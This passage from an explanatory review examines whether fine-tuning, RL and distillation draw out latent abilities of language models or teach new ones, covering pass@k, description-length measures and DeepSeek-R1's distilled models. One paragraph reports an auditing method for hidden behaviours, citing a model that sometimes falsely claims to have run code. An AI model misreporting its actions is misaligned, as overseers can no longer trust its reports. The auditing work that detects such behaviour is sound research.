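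Donoway and colleagues expect this pattern in general. The EDL per example should fall from the start in elicitation, while in teaching it should rise at first and then fall once the model has learned most of the task. They illustrate the rise with a task made up of K separate concepts, where each training example covers one at random. The EDL per example then peaks at about 1.79 × K examples. For 100 concepts, the peak comes at around 179 examples, when the training data has covered about 83 of the concepts and most new examples repeat one of those.

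A model often learns the answer format within the first few examples, which can make the start of a teaching curve look like elicitation, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. EDL also depends on the training settings. For instance, a lower learning rate can make the loss fall more slowly and raise the MDL. So far the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, not RL.

*Bits That Count* applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In some cases, a few bits in a single example gave a model much of the best performance it could reach.

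Such results might be circular if researchers label a skill "latent" because the model learned it quickly. Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment that addresses this problem. The researchers first taught models an underlying skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, so they knew it was present when they fine-tuned the models on the target task. Models that had been taught the skill needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn the target task, and the learning curve changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. Because the skill came from extra training, an elicitation curve shows what a model's current weights contain but not which stage of training supplied it.

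EDL can't yet be used to tell where improvement stops. Donoway and colleagues list it as an open question whether EDL's growth with more data could be used early in training to predict a capability ceiling.

### Training a handful of parameters

Some definitions of a ceiling count the resources that fine-tuning needs, such as the number of trained parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, researchers trained only randomly chosen parameters. Training as few as 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training between thousands and tens of thousands recovered 95%. As more parameters were trained, the share recovered followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off, across model families, sizes and types of task.

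At 16 bits each, 10,000 parameters take up 20 kilobytes. A change that small seems unlikely to teach a model much, so the result is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on these tasks was mostly elicitation. But the percentages are measured relative to full fine-tuning, which is set at 100%, so they can't show whether a better dataset or a stronger teacher might have taken the same model much further.

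Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) turned restricted training into a possible pre-release check in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They fine-tune a model on open examples of a behaviour it may be hiding, but let only a random fraction of the trainable parameters change. They then divide the resulting score by the score from unrestricted training. One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Ordinary prompts did not reveal this behaviour, and an earlier team had found it only through a large automated search. With 5% of the trainable parameters free to change, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

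The model learned nothing when too few parameters were trained, and it learned every behaviour when all of them were, so the difference disappeared. Unrestricted fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to find out what a model already had, though it is the natural way to find out what someone could train it to do. Kane and colleagues studied habits that models were already capable of, not dangerous skills that a model may or may not have. Their method also needed a second model or behaviour for comparison, and they have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

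### Changing only the output layer

Another test limits which part of the model training can change. A language model's last layer converts its internal state into a score for every possible next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained an adjustment to this layer alone in base versions of LLaMA2, so that each would imitate the token probabilities of Meta's official chat version. The earlier layers, which work out how the tokens in a text relate to each other, stayed the same. The researchers counted whatever the adjusted model gained as superficial.

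The adjusted models fully matched the chat versions on tests of toxic and unsafe answers. On average, they recovered 78% of the chat versions' gain on truthfulness and 58% on GSM8K. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 3.7% to 14.0% on GSM8K, while its chat version scored 23.0%. The 13-billion-parameter model went from 6.6% to 22.6%, while its chat version scored 32.4%. On one question about the cost of pastries, the adjusted model set out the steps correctly but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial, but that reasoning needs changes deeper in the model.

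Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the output-layer method to Olmo 3 7B and GSM8K. It produced programs that were longer and less accurate than the best they had found. The output layer holds separate weights for every token in the vocabulary, so even a "superficial" change to it takes a lot of storage. They also see no reason to reserve the word "superficial" for knowledge that a single layer can read out.

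Their criticism is fair if "superficial" means that fine-tuning needs only a small change to the model. A small change spread through the whole model may achieve more than a large change to its last layer, and someone who has the weights can make either. But Chen and colleagues were asking whether fine-tuning alters how a model works through a problem, which task complexity doesn't measure. For a developer worried about ceilings, the output-layer score is useful mainly as a lower bound on what fine-tuning can achieve, because it shows what the model can do when its internal processing stays the same, and an outsider has no reason to accept that restriction.

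### Before release, and when the verdicts conflict

A developer could measure reach by computing the base model's pass@k on a set of hard problems, without training anything. This measure doesn't include whatever the model could learn from new examples.

To measure information, the developer could search for short programs, or fine-tune on growing amounts of data and plot the EDL per example. A curve that falls from the start would suggest that outsiders could bring out the skill with very little effort. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also use their framework to suggest that releasing a model doesn't make a dangerous task much easier if the model contains little information about how to do it. But measuring that information requires the length of the shortest program that works without any model, which they say is hard even to estimate.

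Measuring cost would come closest to what the developer wants to know. The developer could fine-tune the model with larger and larger budgets, record the best score at each, and compare those budgets with what an outsider could afford. The answer would still depend on the quality of the developer's data and the skill of its staff.

These methods can disagree about a single model. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B for GSM8K, the output-layer test implied that the adaptation was deep, since changing the last layer barely improved performance. By their own measure it was shallow, because a fairly short program was enough to produce a large improvement.

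Reach and information can give different answers about new facts. Llama-3-8B could not have learned in pretraining who had the most streamed song of a year that had not ended. Suppose it gives the right name once in a million samples. Measured by reach, the answer is outside what the model can practically produce, so teaching it counts as creating something new. But the answer is about 20 bits away when measured by information, and a hundred such facts would take about 2,000 bits, which is less than the size of the Python script in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs.

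The gap between how much information a skill requires and how much work it takes to find that information can be even larger. For example, a model might perform some task only when its prompt contains a secret 128-bit key. A program that includes the key is very short, so the model almost has the skill if we measure only information. But someone who doesn't know the key might have to try more than 10³⁸ possibilities, which puts the skill out of reach until somebody publishes the key. Fine-tuning has a milder version of the same problem. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. Someone has to do that work only once, and everyone else can then download the 151-kilobyte program.

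## Reinforcement learning and the pass@k dispute

If pretraining limits any kind of fine-tuning, it should limit reinforcement learning (RL), because the model is never shown a better solution than its own. Yet RL with automatic checks drove the rise of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and many researchers took their gains as a sign that models were discovering new ways to reason, as earlier RL programs had discovered new strategies in Go. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used pass@k to argue that RL had only helped models find, in fewer attempts, solutions that their base models could already produce.

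### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that other teams had trained with RL. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The six test sets ranged from GSM8K to the 30 competition problems of AIME24. The researchers sampled 128 answers per problem on most of the larger sets and 1,024 on the hardest competition sets. They gave both versions of each model the same prompt, without worked examples.

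The RL models scored higher with one attempt per problem. The base models' scores rose faster as the number of attempts (k) grew, and they overtook the RL models on every benchmark within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two RL models known for their AIME24 results also fell behind their base models, despite an initial lead of nearly 30 points.

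The researchers also compared which problems each model could solve. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the AIME24 problems at least once, and its RL version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the RL model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those plus four others. The programming and image-based comparisons showed the same crossing, but they began from models that had already been fine-tuned, so they are evidence about what RL adds to a fine-tuned model and only indirectly about pretraining.

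To compare training methods fairly, Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six RL algorithms. They used 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved at three points in a run with GRPO, a widely used algorithm. The Omni-MATH test set contains 821 problems that the model had not trained on.

| | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
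|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the base and RL-trained models are practically level at k = 256. The base model leads by about seven problems on Omni-MATH and trails by five on MATH500. Models trained with three of the other five algorithms scored slightly above the base model on Omni-MATH. So the base model overtakes RL-trained models less consistently than the published curves suggest. There is stronger evidence that RL more than doubled the single-attempt score while leaving the 256-attempt score about the same.

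The best of the six algorithms reached only about 28% on a single attempt, more than 40 points below the base model's 69.1%. A developer could therefore accept everything Yue and colleagues claim, treat 69.1% as a firm ceiling, and still expect large gains from better RL on the same weights.

### How RL could be confined

The case for confinement starts with how RL updates a model. For each problem, GRPO takes a group of answers, eight in these runs, and compares the reward r of each one (1 or 0) with the rest of the group:

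Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one answer in eight is correct, it gets a value of about +2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. Training makes answers with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

When the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a success is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. That is 57% if p is one in ten and 7.7% if p is one in a hundred. If p is one in a million, only about one group in 125,000 contains a success, so in practice the problem never contributes to training.

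RL programs for Go could start from random play because the game has few enough moves for random play to win sometimes, but random strings of tokens almost never solve an equation. As Yue and colleagues explain, a language model needs the habits it learned in pretraining to earn any reward, but those habits also keep its answers close to what it already tends to write. Answers that stray far from those habits are mostly nonsense and fail, so training makes such answers even rarer.

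The same process can make a model lose solutions. Probabilities have to sum to one, so each method that training reinforces takes probability from others. The model also uses one set of weights for all problems, so a habit that works on common problems can spread to the few where only an unusual method works. Yue and colleagues found that the number of problems with no correct answer rose after RL. They checked whether a loss of variety alone was the cause by making the RL model's sampling more random until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its scores at large k improved a little but stayed below the base model's.

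They also used perplexity to measure how predictable the RL model's answers were to the base model, and found them as predictable as the answers the base model itself favours. This is weaker support than it seems, because the test covered two problems and averaged over all the tokens in an answer. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single decisive token to which the base model gave a probability of one in a million would raise perplexity by only about 1.4%.

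The mechanism prevents RL from reaching a distant solution in one step, but the argument also doesn't rule out getting there through many small ones. After a few hundred updates, an answer's probability may have risen from one in a million to one in a hundred.

*Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (Liu, Qian and Chen, 2026) provides evidence on both sides, using a method simpler than RL. The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own correct answers to problems it had failed on the first try but solved within eight samples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 50.3% to 62.6% on LogiQA 2.0, a test of logical reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which solved very few of its failed problems with extra samples, went from 68.5% to 68.8%. The gain depended on how many failed problems the model could solve with more samples, as the confinement argument predicts. But the fine-tuned models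 also solved some new test problems that the original models had missed in eight samples, so training on reachable problems also helped with less reachable ones.

### Lucky answers and what counts as solved

In mathematics, pass@k is usually scored on the final answer alone. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked them at random would be right at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but a base model's answers are more varied than an RL model's, so it should reach the right one by luck more often. That would favour the base model at large k, where it overtakes the RL model.

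To check whether luck explained the correct answers, Yue and colleagues read the solutions. Among the GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of samples, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems and the RL model for 23 of 25. For AIME24, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. On the 18 that remained, the pass@k curves looked much the same as before. On the hardest of those, they found sound reasoning from the base model for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and from the RL model for four of six. Luck therefore helped both models but probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though a handful of AIME problems is weak evidence for this.

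Sound reasoning is also hard to define. Yue and colleagues print two correct AIME24 solutions from the base model as illustrations. In one, about the possessions of 900 residents of a town, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later writes 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, and it reaches the right answer, 73. Its plan was valid, so a generous examiner would award most of the marks, but a strict one would not count the problem as solved. The base model's lead at large k depends on rare successes like this.

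Programming is a better test, because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of unit tests by luck. The curves crossed there too, which is the best reply to the guessing objection, although the programming comparisons didn't start from base models.

Even without lucky guesses, chance affects which problems a model appears able to solve. If a model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, a test with 1,024 attempts will still record no success about 37% of the time. Lists of problems gained or lost through RL therefore include some whose results differed only by chance between two rounds of sampling. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would succeed with an astronomically large k, but reply that the base models succeeded with 128 or 1,024 samples, which are practical to draw.

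Someone who samples a base model many times needs a way to pick out the correct answer. RL always has a checker during training, so pass@k describes fairly well what RL has to work with, but it is a poor description of what most people could do with the base model. A model that gives the answer on the first attempt may be far more useful, or dangerous, than one that gives it on the five-hundredth.

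### Longer training

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that the RL runs they studied were too short and too narrow. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites *ProRL* (2025) as the main case for this view. *ProRL* argues that prolonged RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with more RL would eventually overtake the base model.

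In their own experiment, more training lowered the score at k = 256 on Omni-MATH from 69.1% to 63.9%. But that run used only 2,000 training problems, so at 128 problems per step, the model saw each one about 29 times in 450 steps. Between steps 150 and 450, its single-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on the test problems. The model was increasingly learning those particular problems, so the decline at large k may be due more to repetition than to RL. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 improved the scores at large k, although the base model still scored higher.

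Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to study what RL changes inside a model. An SAE breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", many of which respond to one recognisable kind of text. Researchers normally train a new SAE for each model, so feature 500 in one does not correspond to feature 500 in another. Du and colleagues instead trained a single SAE on activity pooled from the starting model and its later checkpoints, so they could follow each feature through training.

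In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, about ten features accounted for much of the change over 600 steps of RL. The features that grew stronger responded to things like arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the start of a new solution step. Features for the people, objects and units in a problem grew weaker. The reward required the answer to appear inside a particular marker, and the model's score under that rule rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. When the researchers artificially added the strengthened features to the starting model, without any RL, it scored 19.2%. When graded only on whether the right number appeared, the starting model scored 27.5% and the RL model scored 30.8%, so most of the apparent gain came from putting the answer inside the marker.

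A further experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics-focused base model, and 29 GSM8K problems for which its most probable answer was wrong but which it solved after RL. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the base model solved all 29. Single samples were correct 23.5% of the time, and 16 samples were enough to solve 91% of the problems. The base model could already solve these problems some of the time, so the experiment confirms that RL often makes an occasional success dependable. It can't show how far RL might go on problems that the base model hardly ever solves, because the 29 included none.

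A longer run gave a different result. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's progress had seemed to level off, but Du and colleagues traced this to a schedule that gradually shrank its updates. They restarted training with updates of constant size and continued for 2,000 steps. Accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they regard as a modest but real gain in reasoning. They measured this gain on single attempts and didn't test whether the starting model could have found the same solutions with repeated sampling. Even so, a score that stops rising during training may not mark a ceiling, since a training setting may have caused the plateau.

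Formatting doesn't explain everything that RL changed, either. Du and colleagues found a group of features that the RL-trained model needed for arithmetic. Switching them off cut its GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while switching off a set of formatting features made almost no difference. But forcing the arithmetic features on in a base model recovered only about 6 of the roughly 34 points that RL had added. During a long answer, these features stayed active in the RL model and faded in the base model. RL seems to have taught the model to keep a calculation going, an ability that forcing the features on didn't supply.

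Worked examples in the prompt can produce some of RL's gains without further training. In Du and colleagues' tests, the examples raised a base model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached with RL. On MATH-500, which has harder competition problems, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%. The examples therefore gave almost all of RL's improvement on GSM8K and about a third of it on MATH-500.

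### New combinations of old skills

RL can give a model a new ability by making the skills it already has more reliable. Suppose a problem takes 15 arithmetic operations in a row, and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will solve the whole problem on average once in 32,768 attempts, and its pass@128 is about 0.4%. Now suppose RL on shorter problems makes each operation 95% reliable. The model will then solve the long problem in 46% of single attempts. It has learned no new operation, but by any practical test it has gained an ability it lacked. Whether RL "sharpens" existing abilities or "creates" new ones can therefore depend on the length of the test problem.

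To study this properly, researchers need to know what the base model saw in pretraining, and nobody outside the companies knows that for Qwen or LLaMA. So for *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) built the whole training pipeline themselves. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. A program generated each problem from a diagram of quantities that depend on one another, then turned it into a story about something such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of operations in the diagram set the difficulty, and pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations.

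The program had the correct diagram, so it could check every step. An answer counted only if all the steps and the final number were right, which ruled out lucky guesses. The researchers then ran RL with 200,000 samples in each of four difficulty ranges (7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, and 17 to 20) and compared pass@128 before and after.

On problems with up to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range the training problems came from. On longer problems, the outcome depended on the training problems. When RL used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points.

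Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL produces true gains under two conditions. First, pretraining must not have covered the task heavily, or the model can already solve nearly every problem given many samples, which leaves nothing to gain. Second, the RL problems must be at the edge of the model's competence, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. Easier problems only reinforce what it already does well, and much harder ones yield no rewards. They recommend choosing problems that the model fails in one attempt but solves in many, and updating the selection as it improves. The confinement argument leaves room for this kind of gradual progress, since each round of training brings new problems within the model's range.

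A second experiment in the same setup found a limit that pretraining did set. Pretraining included problems of every length in one kind of story, but only the simplest, two-operation problems in another. RL then used both kinds equally, at all lengths. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL failed to carry the model's skill over to it. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems in those stories.

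A model of this size, trained on one family of puzzles, is very different from a commercial one. The experiment shows what RL can do in principle, but it doesn't show how often the two conditions hold for a large model and a task that people care about. Liu and colleagues cite some support from synthetic experiments by Yuan and colleagues, in which fine-tuned models also produced combinations they had not seen before.

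### Tools and many-step tasks

Models increasingly work as agents that search, run programs and act on the results. For these agents, more attempts can't always make up for fewer steps in each attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent has to look up the film to get the director's name, then look up the director. If it can search only once per attempt, repeating the attempt may not help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction.

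They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by RL on 200 questions that required searching a small set of paragraphs. They trained another copy by SFT on expert search records they had constructed for the same questions. They then tested the models on 100 "bridge" questions, like the one about the director, allowing 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. The starting model, which they call the base model although it had already been fine-tuned, solved 77. The RL model solved 81 and the SFT model 73.

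The curves showed the opposite pattern to those of Yue and colleagues. With one attempt, the RL model was slightly behind, at 33.5% against 36.3%. It caught up at about four attempts and had its largest lead at 64. On questions that needed two unrelated searches, its gain over SFT was less clear, and on mathematics without tools it solved 84 of 100 problems, the same number as before. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what an agent can do on tasks where one step builds on another.

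The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. Compared with the starting model, the RL model gained five bridge questions and lost one. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The SFT model went from 84 to 89 on the mathematics problems despite training on no mathematics, so shifts of this size can appear without an obvious cause in the training. 150 steps before the end of training, the RL model solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the starting model. The contrast between RL and SFT is firmer, since the RL model solved nine of the ten bridge questions that only one of the two models solved.

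Zhai and colleagues themselves say that RL shifted probability towards the more successful of the model's existing strategies "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set". On the five questions that the model solved only after RL, the starting model had usually found the right first paragraph but failed to use it for a second search. RL made that step more reliable. This is again a compounding of existing skills, and it counts as an expansion of capability only if anything the model misses in 64 attempts is considered outside its capability.

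Access to search mattered far more than either kind of training. Without searches, the starting model solved 3 of the 100 bridge questions in 64 attempts. With one search per attempt it solved 67, and with two it solved 76. A test that leaves out the tools users will have can miss most of what a released model can do.

### Which findings conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies tested different tasks. The results on Yue and colleagues' mathematics problems, the 29 GSM8K problems, and Zhang and colleagues' problems with up to 10 operations all indicate that when a base model already succeeds occasionally, RL greatly raises single-attempt scores but adds little or nothing at large k. The gains on problems with 15 to 20 operations don't contradict this, because those problems are longer than any in pretraining.

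Zhang and colleagues go further and say that their two conditions explain the results of Yue and colleagues. They argue that pretraining covers standard mathematics and code well. This explanation fits MATH500, where the base model solved 96.2% of problems within 256 attempts and RL had almost nothing left to add. It fits Omni-MATH less well, because the base model failed on about 250 of the 821 test problems, so RL had room to improve at large k but didn't. The choice of training problems may be the reason, since Yue and colleagues split the collection without selecting problems at the edge of the model's competence. Repeating the run with problems selected that way would test this.

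The findings on prolonged training do conflict. Yue and colleagues saw the range of solvable problems shrink as training went on, while *ProRL* reports that it can grow. Yue and colleagues' run reused too small a set of problems to settle the matter, and Du and colleagues' longer run didn't measure pass@k at the end. The missing experiment would train one base model for thousands of steps on a large, varied collection of problems and measure pass@k at intervals, with a checker that doesn't give credit for lucky guesses.

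A developer can reasonably use a base model's pass@k at a few hundred samples to forecast what a short RL run could achieve on familiar kinds of problem. Ni and colleagues' use of it as a stand-in for RL's potential is defensible to that extent. But outsiders with the weights could exceed it by training on problems at the edge of the model's competence, which can extend that competence, and by preparing the model before RL begins. With total compute held fixed, Zhang and colleagues got a score 10.8 points higher on their hardest problems by using part of it for further next-token prediction before RL. Yue and colleagues accept that imitating a stronger teacher can take a model past the limit they found for RL.

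## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models: learning from a stronger teacher

RL can reward only answers that the model itself writes, whereas distillation trains the student on solutions the teacher has already found. Suppose a problem requires five unusual steps, and the student has a 1 in 50 chance of taking each one after getting the previous ones right. It would complete all five about once in 312 million attempts, so an RL run would probably never produce a success to reward. In distillation, the student learns to predict each token of the teacher's solution given the correct text before it. It therefore trains on all five steps every time it goes through the example, and each update makes them more probable.

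### Copying ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed their models came close to its quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

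But training on the conversations brought no improvement over the base model on automatic tests of general knowledge, factual questions or programming, and adding more conversations sometimes lowered the score. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, almost as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time (83%). As with LIMA, people's preferences were a poor guide to how often a model was right.

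A larger base model improved the scores far more than additional conversations did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining, and that open developers should build better base models instead of copying ChatGPT.

Another of their experiments qualifies that conclusion. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained on those alone. The 13-billion-parameter model rose from 20% to 27%, which closed more than half of the gap to ChatGPT. The model probably learned to give the brief answers that the test's exact-match scoring requires, which would be elicitation, since 6,000 invented questions are unlikely to have contained the facts in the test. The same scoring may also explain part of the fall to 15%, because a model trained to chat in paragraphs can include the right answer and still fail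 an exact match. So the experiment is good evidence that general chat data adds little, but weaker evidence about a teacher whose examples cover the specific skill the student lacks.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a teacher of that kind. DeepSeek-R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, often checking a step or trying another approach. DeepSeek built it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), RL alone raised the base model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a longer process that combined SFT with RL produced R1 itself.

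DeepSeek then used R1 to generate about 800,000 samples, including hard problems with full reasoning and tasks such as writing. It fine-tuned six smaller models on these samples for two or three passes, without RL. For comparison, it trained one of the six starting models, Qwen2.5-32B, with RL instead. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

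| Starting model | Later training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distillation | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
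| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Distillation | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (R1, the teacher) | SFT and RL | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The two versions of Qwen2.5-32B started from the same weights, so pretraining can't explain the difference between them. The RL run lasted more than 10,000 steps, with 512 answers per step, so the model trained on over five million of its own answers. That is about six times the number of samples in the distillation set, yet the RL model scored more than 25 points lower than the distilled model on AIME 2024. Letting the RL model answer each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer raised its score to 60.0%, still well below the distilled model's score from a single attempt. A developer who took the RL result as the limit for these weights would have badly underestimated them.

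The comparison doesn't hold total effort fixed, however. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours for the RL and data generation behind R1, after pretraining a model about 20 times the size of the student. Distillation seems to need little compute because this work isn't counted. Leaving it out is right when asking what outsiders can do with released weights, because R1's weights are also public and anyone can train on its answers without repeating that work. The 47.0% result also comes from a single RL recipe, so it doesn't show the most that RL could achieve on Qwen2.5-32B.

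DeepSeek also tried RL on two of its own smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful gain on AIME. The models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The failures had something to do with what the models had learned before RL, and not only with their size, because RL did work on Qwen2-Math-7B, which had seen a great deal of mathematics. After RL, that model reached 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for the official fine-tuned version.

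Gudibande and colleagues' result and DeepSeek's conflict less than they seem to. R1's examples spell out the reasoning, whereas most ChatGPT conversations show only the reply. A large share of R1's examples also concern the same kinds of problem as the tests, and Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation worked when the examples resembled the test. Finally, DeepSeek started with much better students, as Gudibande and colleagues had recommended.

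### Does distillation add solutions or only reliability?

A higher score on single attempts could mean only that the student now reliably gives answers it used to give rarely. Yue and colleagues checked this by using pass@k to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an RL-trained version of it and with DeepSeek's distilled version. Unlike the RL-trained version, the distilled model stayed clearly above the base model across the whole range of k they tested, and they concluded that distillation had brought in new reasoning patterns from R1.

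This is some of the best evidence that fine-tuning can teach reasoning, though it rests on a single distilled model. The distilled and RL-trained versions also came from different teams with different amounts of data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having a teacher from that of having 800,000 examples. The base model's score keeps rising with more attempts, so it might match the distilled model's at some much larger number, but within a practical number of attempts the distilled model could solve more problems than the base model.

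### A thousand examples and the right base model

A model can get most of the benefit of R1's 800,000 distillation samples from far fewer examples, which suggests that R1's students did not learn most of their reasoning from those samples. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which shares its pretraining with DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, on about 800 carefully chosen problems with worked solutions. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5% to 63.3%. Measured from the same starting score, that is more than four-fifths of the gain that DeepSeek's student made with a thousand times as many examples. Training on half of the LIMO set raised the score to 57.5%.

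The s1 project got a similar result with 1,000 questions chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. Its model scored 56.7% on AIME 2024. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes this as proof that the ability to reason is "latent in pretrained weights". That is a fair reading of much of the gain. Eight hundred solutions can't contain all the algebra, geometry and number theory needed for a competition, so the model must have already known most of it. The examples can show the model how to work through a long problem by trying something, checking it, and going back if it fails. In a related experiment with 17,000 examples, solutions that ended in the wrong answer worked almost as well as correct ones, provided the reasoning had the right structure. That result would be hard to explain if the student were learning mathematics from the examples.

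The kind of example mattered much more than the number of examples. After training on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, the same model scored only 6.5%, lower than before the training.

The most direct test of pretraining's effect is in *LIMO*, which fine-tuned two models of the same size on the same 800 solutions. The older model, Qwen1.5-32B, reached 9.2% on AIME 2024, while Qwen2.5-32B reached 63.3%. If the examples alone could teach competition mathematics, the older model should have learned it too, so the 54-point gap suggests that the newer model had acquired most of what it needed before fine-tuning.

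Some of that gap may not come from pretraining. Developers also change their later training between generations, and newer pretraining text may contain worked reasoning written by other models. If it does, part of the advantage of a "better base" comes from earlier distillation. To avoid this, DeepSeek ran one of its RL experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model.

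The 9.2% that Qwen1.5-32B reached with 800 examples isn't its ceiling either. Hassid and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model from random weights to 43% by training it on 3.2 million answers. A pretrained model more than four times that size should be able to do at least as well with the same data. A weaker base model seems to need more examples to reach a given score, in this case perhaps thousands of times as many. Someone with access to a teacher that writes examples on demand can still reach that score by paying for more of them.

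### Students that are too small

A stronger teacher isn't always better for a small student. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer don't consistently benefit from long chains of reasoning or from larger teachers. They did better when trained on a mixture of long and short solutions, or of solutions from a large teacher and a smaller one. A beginner might have the same trouble with a professor's lecture notes, which assume things the beginner hasn't yet mastered.

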